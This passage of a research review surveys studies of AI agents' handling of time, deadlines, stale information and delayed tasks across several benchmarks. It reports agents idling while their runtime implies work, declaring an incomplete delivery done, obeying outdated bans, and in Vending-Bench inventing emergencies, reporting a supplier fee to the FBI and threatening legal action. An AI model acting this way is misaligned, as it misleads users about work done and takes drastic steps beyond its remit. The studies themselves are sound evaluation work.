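### On time but not working

An agent can finish its task long before its run ends, even if the run ends at the right time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used transcripts to classify 158 of Astra's runs. In 14 of them (9%), the agent appeared to finish and then issued a command to wait. In another 74, it went back over earlier work.

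All 14 sleeping runs were among the 49 on-time runs on tasks with tools. The researchers judged that the agent was still clearly working near the end in only 11 of the 49, where the result changed during the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was running. The remaining 24 ended in re-checking, which may or may not have been useful. Fable also filled time when it did try to comply. It found the answer to one science question in about 20 seconds, then kept calling the clock until the requested 75 seconds were over.

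The scores suggest that the agents often had little useful work to do in the extra time. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same for both on nearly two thirds of tasks. The longest request scored higher on about a quarter of tasks and lower on about one in eight. Astra worked about 12 times as long on the longest requests as on the shortest and improved on 23% of tasks, while Fable improved on about as many by working less than twice as long. Each request was run only once, so some of those improvements were probably luck.

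Extra time rarely helped, but on one computer-use task Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. A user who stopped requesting more time would miss such gains, and it is hard to know in advance which tasks will benefit.

Whether sleeping is a fault depends on the job. An agent that has to watch a message channel until 18:00 should spend most of the time asleep. An agent with an hour to improve a program should either work for the full hour or report that it finished early, because a user who sees only the runtime will assume the agent was working throughout.

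### Negotiating against a deadline

In AgentTime, an agent that misjudges the time can usually still hand in good work, but Sehgal and colleagues studied a case in which running out of time means failure. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on terms such as salary, vacation days and start date. Each had a private table of what the options were worth to it, and some combinations were good for both. At each turn, an agent could accept the latest offer, propose another, or walk away.

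The pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The program deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute, and both agents' instructions included this rule. In the control condition, the agents learned only the total time, at the start. In the other condition, each message also came with the remaining time, for example "137 seconds left".

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) in the control condition and 97 of 300 (32%) with the countdown. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents were much more likely to accept one when they could see how much time was left.

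The agents failed even though they could negotiate and had enough information to estimate the time. When the limit was five to nine turns, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time. Their messages in the control condition averaged 93 words, which takes about 37 seconds at 150 words a minute, so five messages take about 186 seconds, well within even the shortest deadline. The agents had the rule and the full conversation, but apparently did not do this calculation or did not act on it.

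A further experiment points to the second explanation. Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a reminder, without any numbers, to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching. This produced even more deals than the countdown. So part of the problem was acting on the deadline, and the agents did not always need an exact time to do that. Constant reminders to hurry would be a poor solution for the release agent, though, because its job is to wait until 18:00.

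In May 2026 the researchers also tried telling the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each action. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time only | Countdown at each turn | Instruction to track time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

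The instruction worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, worse for GPT-4.1, and not at all for GPT-5-mini. Nobody could have predicted this from the countdown results alone, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

The main result does not depend on the simulated speech. Without it, and with a deadline of 30 seconds, the deal rate rose from 1% to 84% when the agents saw the countdown. How far the result extends to other models and bargains is less clear. The countdown made a statistically significant difference for five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no deals in any condition, so its results are weak evidence of how it handles time. In a second, harder negotiation, the countdown raised the deal rate from zero to at most 5%. Sehgal and colleagues did not compare the agents with human negotiators, and they tested only models from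 2025.

### Clocks and reminders in agent products

OpenAI added automatic time reminders to the command-line version of Codex in June 2026. According to Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks software releases, a test version of June 16 added a tool that lets the agent pause (*Codex CLI 0.141.0-alpha.3*, 2026). Time-based reminders followed on June 18 (*Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2*, 2026), and a tool for reading the current time on June 19 (*Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.4*, 2026).

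*Time-Aware Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the harness can insert the current time before it sends a request to the model, and that the model can also check the clock itself. A developer can set how often the time reminders appear. The stable version came out on June 22.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* that the reminders give the time in UTC, the international reference time. In summer, 18:00 in London is 17:00 UTC, so an agent that compares the manager's "18:00" directly with the reminder would release an hour late. Vaughan also describes an option for another program to supply the clock, which should be useful for tests that simulate passing time.

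Reminders of this kind address some of the failures in the experiments. A reminder before the first request would give an agent like Fable the correct starting point, so it would not count from its first look at the clock. But the harness adds the time only between requests, so a reminder would not interrupt an agent that reasons for ten minutes without a break. Reminders also would not ensure that an agent keeps to a schedule. All the agents in AgentTime could check a clock, and their share of on-time runs still ranged from 4% to 63%.

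The harness can enforce a limit that really matters. The June version of Codex also introduced token budgets, which Vaughan (2026) describes in a guide to the release. The harness counts the tokens used by all of a session's agents, reminds the agents how many are left, and aborts the turn when the budget runs out. This caps token use even if the model doesn't act on any of the reminders. But a hard stop can leave a job half done, so an agent in the middle of publishing an update still needs to judge whether it has enough tokens left to finish.

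## Do agents recognize when earlier information is no longer true?

Knowing that four hours have passed helps an agent only if it can judge what may have changed. At 18:00, the release agent can rely on its 14:05 check of the channel, which may be out of date, or check again, which takes extra work.

### When checking again pays

Suppose objections arrive at random, at a steady average rate r. The chance that at least one has arrived after time t is:

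`P(change) = 1 − exp(−r × t)`

If acting on stale information causes a loss L, and looking again costs c, then looking pays when:

`(1 − exp(−r × t)) × L > c`

Suppose the team's engineers raise one objection every 10 hours on average, so r is 0.1 per hour. Suppose also that releasing over an objection means a loss of 100 units, and reading the channel a loss of 1. Four hours after the last check, the chance of an objection is 33% and the expected loss from releasing without looking is 33 units, so the agent should look. After only one minute, the chance is 0.17% and the expected loss is 0.17 units, which is less than the loss from reading the channel, so the agent should release without looking. The two losses are equal when the chance reaches 1%, after about six minutes.

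That figure depends heavily on the team. With one objection an hour, the break-even point is 36 seconds, and with one every 100 hours it is about an hour. An agent that learned on one team to trust a check for six minutes would check too rarely on a busier team and too often on a quieter one. These figures are only rough because they assume a steady rate, and objections tend to come in bursts, for example just after somebody starts testing an update.

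The timing of the check also matters. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) splits the age of evidence into the time from check to decision and the time from decision to action, g. However fresh the evidence is at the decision, the chance that it still holds at the action is at most exp(−r × g). If the release agent decides at 14:05, straight after checking, and releases at 18:00, that chance is at most 68%. Only a later check, or news that reaches the agent before it acts, can raise this limit.

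Looking again takes time and money, and it can also do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-14B, in a text game about household chores. Partway through a task, they replaced the agent's current observation with an older one or removed its content, then continued the task twice from that point, once with an extra "look" command and once without. An extra look can rescue a task that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. A learned rule that triggered a look only when the likely benefit outweighed the likely harm raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, or nine more successes in 300 runs.

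*Words to World* reports a related result for agents that diagnose patients from health data. Requiring them to observe for nine hours, instead of letting them choose how long, raised the cost of observation by 40.6% without making the diagnoses more accurate.

### TicToc: look again or answer from memory?

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models choose as people would between answering from an earlier tool result and calling the tool again. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In a typical conversation, the agent looks something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that the old result could answer.

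Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The typical gaps depend on how fast the scenario changes.

| Scenario | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, such as an airline's baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderate, such as hotel availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast, such as live auction prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

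At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 on which these people had a clear preference, and ran 18 models on them with and without a timestamp on every message. They published the work again in July 2026, in the *Findings* of the ACL conference, with the same main result.

The score averages two percentages. One is how often the model calls the tool when people want it to, and the other is how often it answers directly when people prefer that. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

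The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model passed 65% with them. Many models reacted to the timestamps by calling tools more often, both when people wanted a call and when they didn't. This barely raises the score, because the extra unwanted calls offset the extra wanted ones. Spelling out the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most 1 to 4 points, so difficulty subtracting timestamps was not the main problem.

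Cheng and colleagues searched the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models for references to time. In each model, fewer than 4% of the traces cited a timestamp, and between 9% and 16% used any word about time. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, so they may have been using the number of messages as a rough sign of age.

A general reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to check again clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the other models.

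Training worked better. The researchers trained five open models of at most 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They gave the most weight to cases where the annotators were most certain. The training set covered 50 scenarios and the test set the other 26, so a model might train on bank interest rates and then be tested on intensive-care monitors. All five models improved by a wide margin on the test scenarios.

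This is useful evidence that the skill can carry over to new subjects. But the held-out conversations had the same format as the training ones, came from the same generator and used the same range of time gaps. Part of the gain could have come from learning that a gap of several hours usually means the information should be checked again. The experiment also tests only a single decision, so it doesn't show whether the trained models would check at sensible times during a long task.

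### Is human preference the right answer key?

TicToc measures how well models agree with people about when to check, and people can be wrong. By the calculation above, the right choice depends on how quickly the information changes, the loss from relying on outdated information, and the effort of checking. The annotators had no figures for any of these, and the conversations were synthetic, so their judgments couldn't be compared with whether a real hotel had sold out. If people overestimate how quickly rooms sell, a model that agrees with them will check too often.

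The procedure may also have made the labels more consistent than people's judgments are. Annotators saw all three time gaps together, while a model sees only one, and the comparison may have encouraged them to treat the longest gap as the one that called for looking again. Cheng and colleagues also rejected submissions from annotators who repeatedly chose to look again after a short gap but not after a long one. That filter seems fair, since the chance that something has changed can only grow with time.

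TicToc dropped the unclear versions, which made up 46% of the total, so it provides little evidence about close calls. This gap is a limited problem because looking and not looking have almost the same expected value near the break-even point, so a wrong choice there does little damage. The remaining cases should be easy. For example, an auction price from three hours ago is clearly out of date, even if you don't know exactly how fast the price changes. Annotator error probably doesn't explain scores below 65% on questions like that.

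The objection doesn't explain away the models' failures, but it does limit what we can conclude from the training result. The trained models learned to check when people would check, which may or may not reduce losses. Finding out would take a test with a known rate of change, a known loss from acting on outdated information and a known penalty for each check.

### Newer models and an appointment that has passed

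TicToc tested models from 2025 or earlier. A November 2026 study by Su and colleagues suggests that some newer models are better at noticing when they need the date. In that study, a user returns to an old conversation after an appointment has passed. The four models that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 157 of 168 replies when the request left out the date, and in 30 of 168 when the request included it. TicToc looked for this kind of selective behavior, although deciding whether to check a clock is easier than judging whether a hotel room is still free.

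Using the date was harder. Su and colleagues examined 346 replies from after the appointment, when the models had access to the current date. In 342 of them, the model stated in its reasoning that the appointment had passed, but in 116 of those it still treated the appointment as upcoming in its answer. Nearly all of these failures came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58 of 87 replies) and Qwen3.5-397B (53 of 88). The model hy3 made the mistake in 5 of 87 replies, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84. The difference between the two DeepSeek versions suggests that developers can fix this fault, though the study doesn't identify what changed.

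The models were not more careful after a longer absence. When the harness supplied the clock reading, they treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 replies after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. An agent that followed the re-checking calculation would trust the old information less as time passed.

When the harness also compared the dates and told the model that the scheduled date had passed, the error count fell from 73 to 0 across 123 matched pairs. But about half of the replies used wording associated with a completed appointment, although the records did not show whether the user had attended. The word search behind that figure also counts hedged mentions. An agent that is told a plan has expired still has to treat the outcome as unknown. All the conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

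### STALE: changes that nobody spells out

A passed date is a fairly obvious sign that information is stale, but often the sign is news about something else. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of 400 cases of the second kind, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day. Months later, the same user mentions a broken leg. Nobody says that the cycling has stopped, but an assistant should work that out. The benchmark tests this in three ways:

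- **A direct question.** Does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **A false premise.** Since the user rides every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **An ordinary request.** Can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week?

In half of the cases, the old and new statements concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact also changes another, as with the leg and the commute. The table combines the two halves.

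| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing model, scoring 55.2%. When asked directly, it usually knew that the old information was out of date, but it mostly went along with requests that assumed the information was still true. All three tests were harder when a change to one fact affected another. On the direct question, Gemini scored 92% when both statements concerned the same fact and 69% when they concerned different facts.

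Some of the grading is debatable. A person with a broken leg might still want a bicycle maintenance plan. In another case, a user who once felt settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has moved, but the user could be on vacation. The exact scores are therefore less informative than the gap between the direct question and the other two tests, which is large for the two strongest models.

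Chao and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in LightMem, a system that stores notes from past conversations and retrieves the relevant ones. For the direct and false-premise questions, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time. Even when it had that information, the model failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise ones. The problem began when LightMem first received the new information. In 60.5% of cases, the three notes it recalled for comparison included the outdated one, but it marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. Both the old and new notes then remained in memory, and the old one usually ranked higher.

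CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, makes this decision when the news arrives. For each old note that might be affected, a model chooses whether to keep it, retire it, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. It also searches related topics, so news about a leg can change a note about commuting. Running on GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but most of the gain came from the first two tests. On ordinary requests, which are closest to normal use, it scored 37.5%, well below Gemini without CUPMEM.

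Strong models do much better when the harness gives them the new information and asks them to reconsider. In one test by Merimi and colleagues, an assistant has already chosen a restaurant for the evening when a notice announces a power cut at a substation. Background notes link the substation to the restaurant's district. Given the related notices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly kept or changed 99.2% of 128 such decisions. Qwen3-235B scored 70.3%, and it wrongly dropped the original choice every time a related disruption would end before the user's plans began. The prompt in these tests tells the model that a decision is open for revision, whereas in STALE the model has to notice that itself. These tests don't measure whether agents in the middle of a job drop a plan after such news.

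### Finding the outdated record

An agent with a long memory can't check everything, so it has to choose what to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of only two. One note said that a discount had lost customers and should not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn that ban, but an agent could learn this only by looking up the note's source.

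The six models in the main runs, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up the ban only about 20% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban in the note with neutral text, they looked up the same note about 70% of the time. Apparently the agents saw a firm rule as settled and used their checks on other things. When the ban was out of date, they still followed it in about three quarters of cases.

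The agents had no trouble using the correction once they saw it. When the harness used one of the two checks on the ban, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each note did not clearly change what the agents checked. Their checks did change when one added sentence told them to prefer notes that state a limit on an action they are considering. In the experiment that tested this instruction, it worked about as well as choosing the right record for them.

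These agents gave too little weight to L. The note most worth checking is one where a change is likely and missing it would have serious consequences, and a rule that blocks the tempting option is a good candidate. The agents also erred on the side of caution, obeying a ban that no longer applied. For the release agent, relying on an expired permission would be more dangerous, but the experiment did not test that.

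The search software can also return the wrong record to the agent. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team, with dated Wikidata entries as the answer key. The current value can be identified from the dates, which avoids the problem with human preference. On the 468 test facts, a standard search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Old and current entries for a cyclist's team both name the same cyclist, so they match the question about equally well.

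Putting the newer of the top two results first raised the share of current answers to 92.5%, but the old version was still in the results, and one of the two models that read them did worse than before. Overwriting the old version avoids this, but the software has to detect that two statements concern the same fact. A common method, which compares the statements' similarity, ranked the current version first for 85.9% of facts when every statement used a full name, and for 51.3% when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Work messages are full of short forms like "the update" and "the freeze", so the release agent's notes would probably have the same problem.

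### Feeding in the time outside the text

All of these systems receive the time as text, which a model may overlook and a user can contradict. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, August 2026) instead fed the elapsed time into the internal calculations of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without writing it in the prompt.

Their method turns the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers, made up of 15 pairs of waves of different lengths and a logarithm. At many points inside the model, these numbers adjust its internal values, h:

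`h′ = h + α × (γ × h + β)`

The elapsed time determines γ, which scales the values, and β, which shifts them. Training sets α, which controls how strongly time affects the result. Because α starts at zero, the model initially behaves like the original. Training left the original weights unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added ones, about 0.3% of the total.

In the benchmark, the model must choose one of four actions by applying a fixed rule. For example, if a stored result is valid for an hour, the model should reuse it after 30 minutes and refresh it after two hours. The model chose correctly 93% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers set the hidden time to zero, and to 33% when they replaced it with the time from another example. When the replacement time called for a different action among the four, the model chose that action about nine times in ten. The model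 was clearly using the hidden time, but it had no way to notice that the time was wrong.

Giving the model the elapsed time as ordinary text worked better than using the hidden clock: a version trained with the time in its prompt scored 99%. The untrained model scored about 37% with or without the time in its prompt, so training mattered more than how the model received the time. The hidden clock's advantage is that users can't edit it. When the prompt gave a false time, the model used the hidden clock's time in 91% of cases.

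The model scored 94% on rephrased questions and 84% on lengths of time it had not seen. It scored only 51% when tested solely on the rule to wait until a usage quota resets, which it had seen in training only in combination with other rules. It often waited after the quota had already reset. In TicToc, trained models improved on new subjects. Together, these results suggest that training may carry over to new topics more easily than to new kinds of rule. Both experiments used small models, so larger ones may generalize better.

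Ordinary code that applied the rules got every ChronoState question right. When a team knows its rule, the harness can enforce it, for example by blocking any release if the agent last read the channel more than six minutes ago. The agent's own judgment matters for information that nobody thought to write a rule about.

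## Do agents change their plans and carry out delayed tasks when the situation calls for it?

When someone extends the freeze to 19:00, an agent that notices the message must still drop the old plan, make a new one, and remember to carry it out more than an hour later. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test these skills. They use tasks in which the plan fails partway through, a simulated week of errands, and a small business that has to run for months.

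### A plan that fails halfway

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, built 227 tasks in which something changes and breaks the obvious plan. Each task contains at least one trigger, which has a condition c and an effect e. At every step, the program checks whether the condition holds for the current state s and the current time and place x. If it does, the effect changes the state:

`if c(s, x) = 1, then s becomes e(s)`

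In one task, a user wants a batch of insulin to reach a clinic without getting warmer than 8°C. The obvious plan has six steps: create a shipment, look up the clinic's opening hours, assign a refrigerated vehicle, plan the route, dispatch the vehicle and register the delivery. If the clinic announces an emergency closure while the vehicle is already on its way, the closure shortens the clinic's hours and moves the end of the delivery window from 17:00 to 10:00.

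The agent can discover this by looking up the hours again or asking the user, played by another language model. It then has to cancel the delivery and start a new one with a faster vehicle and a direct route, which takes eight steps. A program checks the final state against a list of requirements, such as that the clinic received the insulin before 10:00. The environment is turn-based, so slowness can't explain a failure.

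The benchmark covers nine kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Window expiry | A hotel booking times out while the agent is still planning. |
| Priority reorder | An airline moves a flight earlier, which ruins the transfers. |
| Quota reset | Promotional tickets expire at midnight, partway through the session. |
| Site mismatch | A reserved vehicle is now at a different depot. |
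| Dependency block | A warehouse lockdown stops everything that ships from it. |
| Route restriction | New customs rules close a border crossing. |
| Resource shift | Peak demand draws cars away from residential areas. |
| Failure cascade | An outage at a hub disrupts stock at regional warehouses. |
| Handoff failure | A medical sample misses its time slot because two clocks disagree. |

In 30 of the tasks, the change leaves no way to succeed. The agent passes if it recognizes this and tells the user.

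Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 35.39%, less than a percentage point ahead of GPT-5.4. The table shows these two models, the best open model, and a small model that Hui and colleagues trained for such tasks.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
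| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on such tasks | 29.1% | 19.9% | 14.1% | 64.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 18.3% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 10.6% |

Agents score well on impossible tasks partly because giving up is the right answer. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 13% overall, slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini scored.

The models coped fairly well when a time window expired, a vehicle was at the wrong depot or cars moved to another area. They did much worse when they had to reorder their priorities or find a way around a closed route, and when one failure caused later ones. More attempts helped, but even when one success in eight tries was enough, the best model stayed below 50%. Many real agents get only one try, because they can't undo an action such as sending out a delivery van with the wrong cargo.

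A low score could mean that the tasks are hard even when nothing changes. To check, Hui and colleagues removed the triggers and restored the requirements of the original plan. All four models they compared did better on these static versions, which means the changes add difficulty. The models also ranked differently, so a team can't pick the best replanner from scores in a static environment.

However, a change also makes a task longer. The insulin delivery task grows from six steps to about 13, and a model that makes occasional mistakes would do worse on 13 steps even if it had no special trouble with change. A fairer comparison would use unchanging tasks of the same length. Some tasks may also be faulty. A language model generated them, and although people then checked them, the published insulin example gives the clinic's new closing time as noon in one place and 10:00 in another.

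### How the repairs go wrong

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring errors. One, which they call stale-state execution, is acting on outdated information. In their example, an agent has to start watering a field at 07:00 through three valves. It asks for an irrigation schedule and learns that no schedule of that name exists. Instead of creating one, it guesses more than 20 other names, then closes two of the valves without checking the field again. The agent's information may not have been outdated, since the schedule may never have existed. Either way, the remedy is to check the current state before trying again.

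An agent can also notice a problem but misdiagnose its cause. One agent was booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris via Amsterdam when a new rule required the passenger to have a transit visa there. The booking system rejected the passenger as ineligible for the route. The agent treated this as a formatting problem and tried other ways of writing the passenger and flight numbers. It then confirmed that the flight still had seats and tried once more. After that, it gave up on Amsterdam and chose a connection through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

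The remaining error is failing to check that the revised plan achieved the goal. An agent had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine to a clinic by 15:00. When the refrigeration failed at the main warehouse, the agent correctly switched to a second one, which had only 320 doses. It sent those, received confirmation of the dispatch, and reported the task complete. The clinic was 180 doses short, although a third warehouse had 200. The release agent could make the same mistake by reporting a successful release because its command ran without an error, even if half of the servers still had the old version.

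Training seems to reduce these errors somewhat. Hui and colleagues had a language model edit 2,212 example runs to remove blind retries and add a fresh look at the state after each change and a final check. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 25.11% after training on the edited runs, compared with 23.10% after training on the unedited ones. It also needed 15 tool calls per task instead of 33. Further training by trial and error raised its score to 27.17%.

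The abstract's claim that this model outperforms frontier models is true of only some of them. Eight of the 20 other models in the comparison scored higher, including all five closed ones. It beat several much larger open models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 26.29%. About 43% of its improvement over the untrained version came from the impossible tasks, which make up 13% of the benchmark, so a good part of what it learned was when to give up. The training tasks also came from the same generator as the benchmark and covered the same nine kinds of change, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds.

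### A week of errands

A delayed task is one to do later, at a set time or when a set event occurs. Psychologists call remembering such tasks prospective memory. One of their tests for it is Virtual Week, a board game in which players go through simulated days and must remember errands. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week into a text game for agents, with 80 steps and 81 scored tasks.

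At each step, the agent reads a short scene and picks one of three everyday activities to move the day along. It can also choose actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. At breakfast, for example, the menu includes taking an antibiotic, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug. The antibiotic is due then, the form isn't due until a clinic's website posts it, and cleaning the mug is a decoy.

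The scene doesn't give the time, so the agent has to ask for it. Another 15 tasks depend on news that the agent sees only if it checks a channel such as email, a calendar or a library account. Seven tasks carry over to a later day, and 11 updates cancel, reschedule or otherwise change earlier instructions.

The score, called F1, combines correct actions (hits), wrong actions and misses:

`F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + wrong actions + misses)`

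If three tasks are due and the agent does two, it scores 80% for that step. If it does one and a decoy, it scores 40%. An agent that chose everything on the menu would do every due task but also take a wrong action for every other item, while an agent that never acted would score zero. A task done one step late counts as both a miss and a wrong action.

Under the formula, at a score of about 65%, one extra hit makes up for about two extra wrong actions. That may be reasonable for household errands, but it would be a bad rule for the release agent, because publishing during a freeze is much worse than publishing a little late. A team should therefore look at misses and wrong actions separately.

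### What to-do lists and reminders changed

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models through the same week in several setups. In one, the model kept a to-do list that it rewrote at every step. In others, the harness periodically suggested checking the channels, either automatically or only if the model had turned these suggestions on. In another, three helper agents proposed checks and tasks to a coordinator.

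| Setup | Average F1 | Tasks from an earlier day | Tasks affected by updates | Wrong actions | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 | 106 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 | 118 |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 | 130 |
| Reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 32.1% | 44.4% | 422 | 172 |
| Reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 | 203 |
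| Coordinator with three helpers | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 | 1,661 |

The two middle columns give the share of those tasks that the agents did on time, and the last two columns are totals for all eight models.

The best average, 65.1%, is the average of all eight models with optional reminders, although the abstract attributes it to a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no help. The strongest models were therefore considerably better at delayed tasks than the abstract suggests.

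The evidence for the advantage of optional reminders is also weak. Most of the advantage comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the to-do list averages 65.0% and optional reminders 64.1%. Each combination of model and setup ran only once through a single fixed week, so we can't tell from these results which is better.

The automatic reminders involved a trade-off between catching tasks and acting too often. With a reminder every 30 minutes, agents did 15.8% of the tasks that depended on hidden channels other than the clock, compared with 10.0% with optional reminders. They also took 489 wrong actions instead of 178, which more than cancelled the gain. The reminder only suggested looking at the channels, but it apparently prompted the models to act as well.

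With the to-do list, agents took the fewest wrong actions but missed more tasks from earlier days than they did without it. This may be because Liu and Gabriel limited the list to the five most urgent items, so a task for Thursday could drop off on Tuesday. A team that gives its agent a to-do list should check what happens when the list is full.

Hidden channels were the hardest part in every setup. The models working alone made only 106 checks in 640 steps, even though checking didn't lower the score. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the library account. But more checking wasn't enough, since the coordinator and its helpers made 1,661 checks and still completed only 5% of the tasks that depended on hidden channels.

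PM-Bench is easier than real work in one respect. The harness calls the agent at every step and shows it a menu that includes the tasks it is supposed to remember. The release agent gets no such menu at 18:00, and it isn't called at all unless it has scheduled its own wake-up.

### Separating the intention from the action

An agent that remembers a task may do it too early because something reminds it of the task. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that stores intentions separately from the decision to act on them. Each record contains a goal, a condition if there is one, whether the task recurs, and links to the messages behind it. If somebody reschedules the task, the system links the new message to the record and leaves the original in place.

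When something relevant happens, a model reviews the linked messages and the current situation. It can then act, look up a missing fact, wait, or close the record if the goal has been met or withdrawn. After the model acts on a one-time task, the system deletes the record so that the model doesn't act twice. The release agent's record would contain the goal of publishing the update, the condition about 18:00 and objections, and links to the manager's message and the later extension.

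Compared with no added memory, the new system raised PM-Bench scores from 52.2% to 76.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 45.6% to 73.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 47.8% to 70.1% for GPT-4o. Haiku's false alarms fell from 46 to 6 over the 80 steps. In one example, a user cancelled a planned call to an insurance company. The new system dropped the task, while A-Mem, an existing memory system, suggested the call before it was due and again after the user cancelled it.

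Much of that gain doesn't require this design. An existing system that watches an agent and sends it selected reminders reached 72.7%, 64.8% and 69.1% with the same three models. For Sonnet and Haiku, the new system also received feedback from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day, which a deployed agent would not normally get. With GPT-4o, the new system ran PM-Bench without this feedback and scored less than one point higher than the reminder system.

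Bei and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Discarding the stored intentions after every event lowered Sonnet's and Haiku's scores by only about two points, perhaps because the models could still find the original instructions in their context. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered Haiku's score by 8.45 points and more than doubled its false-alarm rate. So the system seems to have helped Haiku mainly by finding the right evidence for deciding whether to act.

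### Deliveries that had not arrived

Agents in early 2025 had trouble with a much simpler kind of waiting. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. The agent ordered stock by email, and the supplier delivered it a few days later. Each action moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

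The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, often because the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. On the morning of the expected arrival date given in the order confirmation, the agent sent a helper agent to fill the machine. The helper reported errors because the delivery came later in the day. The agent could have recovered by waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock again that evening.

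Some agents responded to emergencies that did not exist. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and later threatened the supplier with legal action on one second's notice. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a long breakdown when it found that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine.

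A full memory doesn't explain these collapses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, Backlund and Petersson found that agents with more memory did worse.

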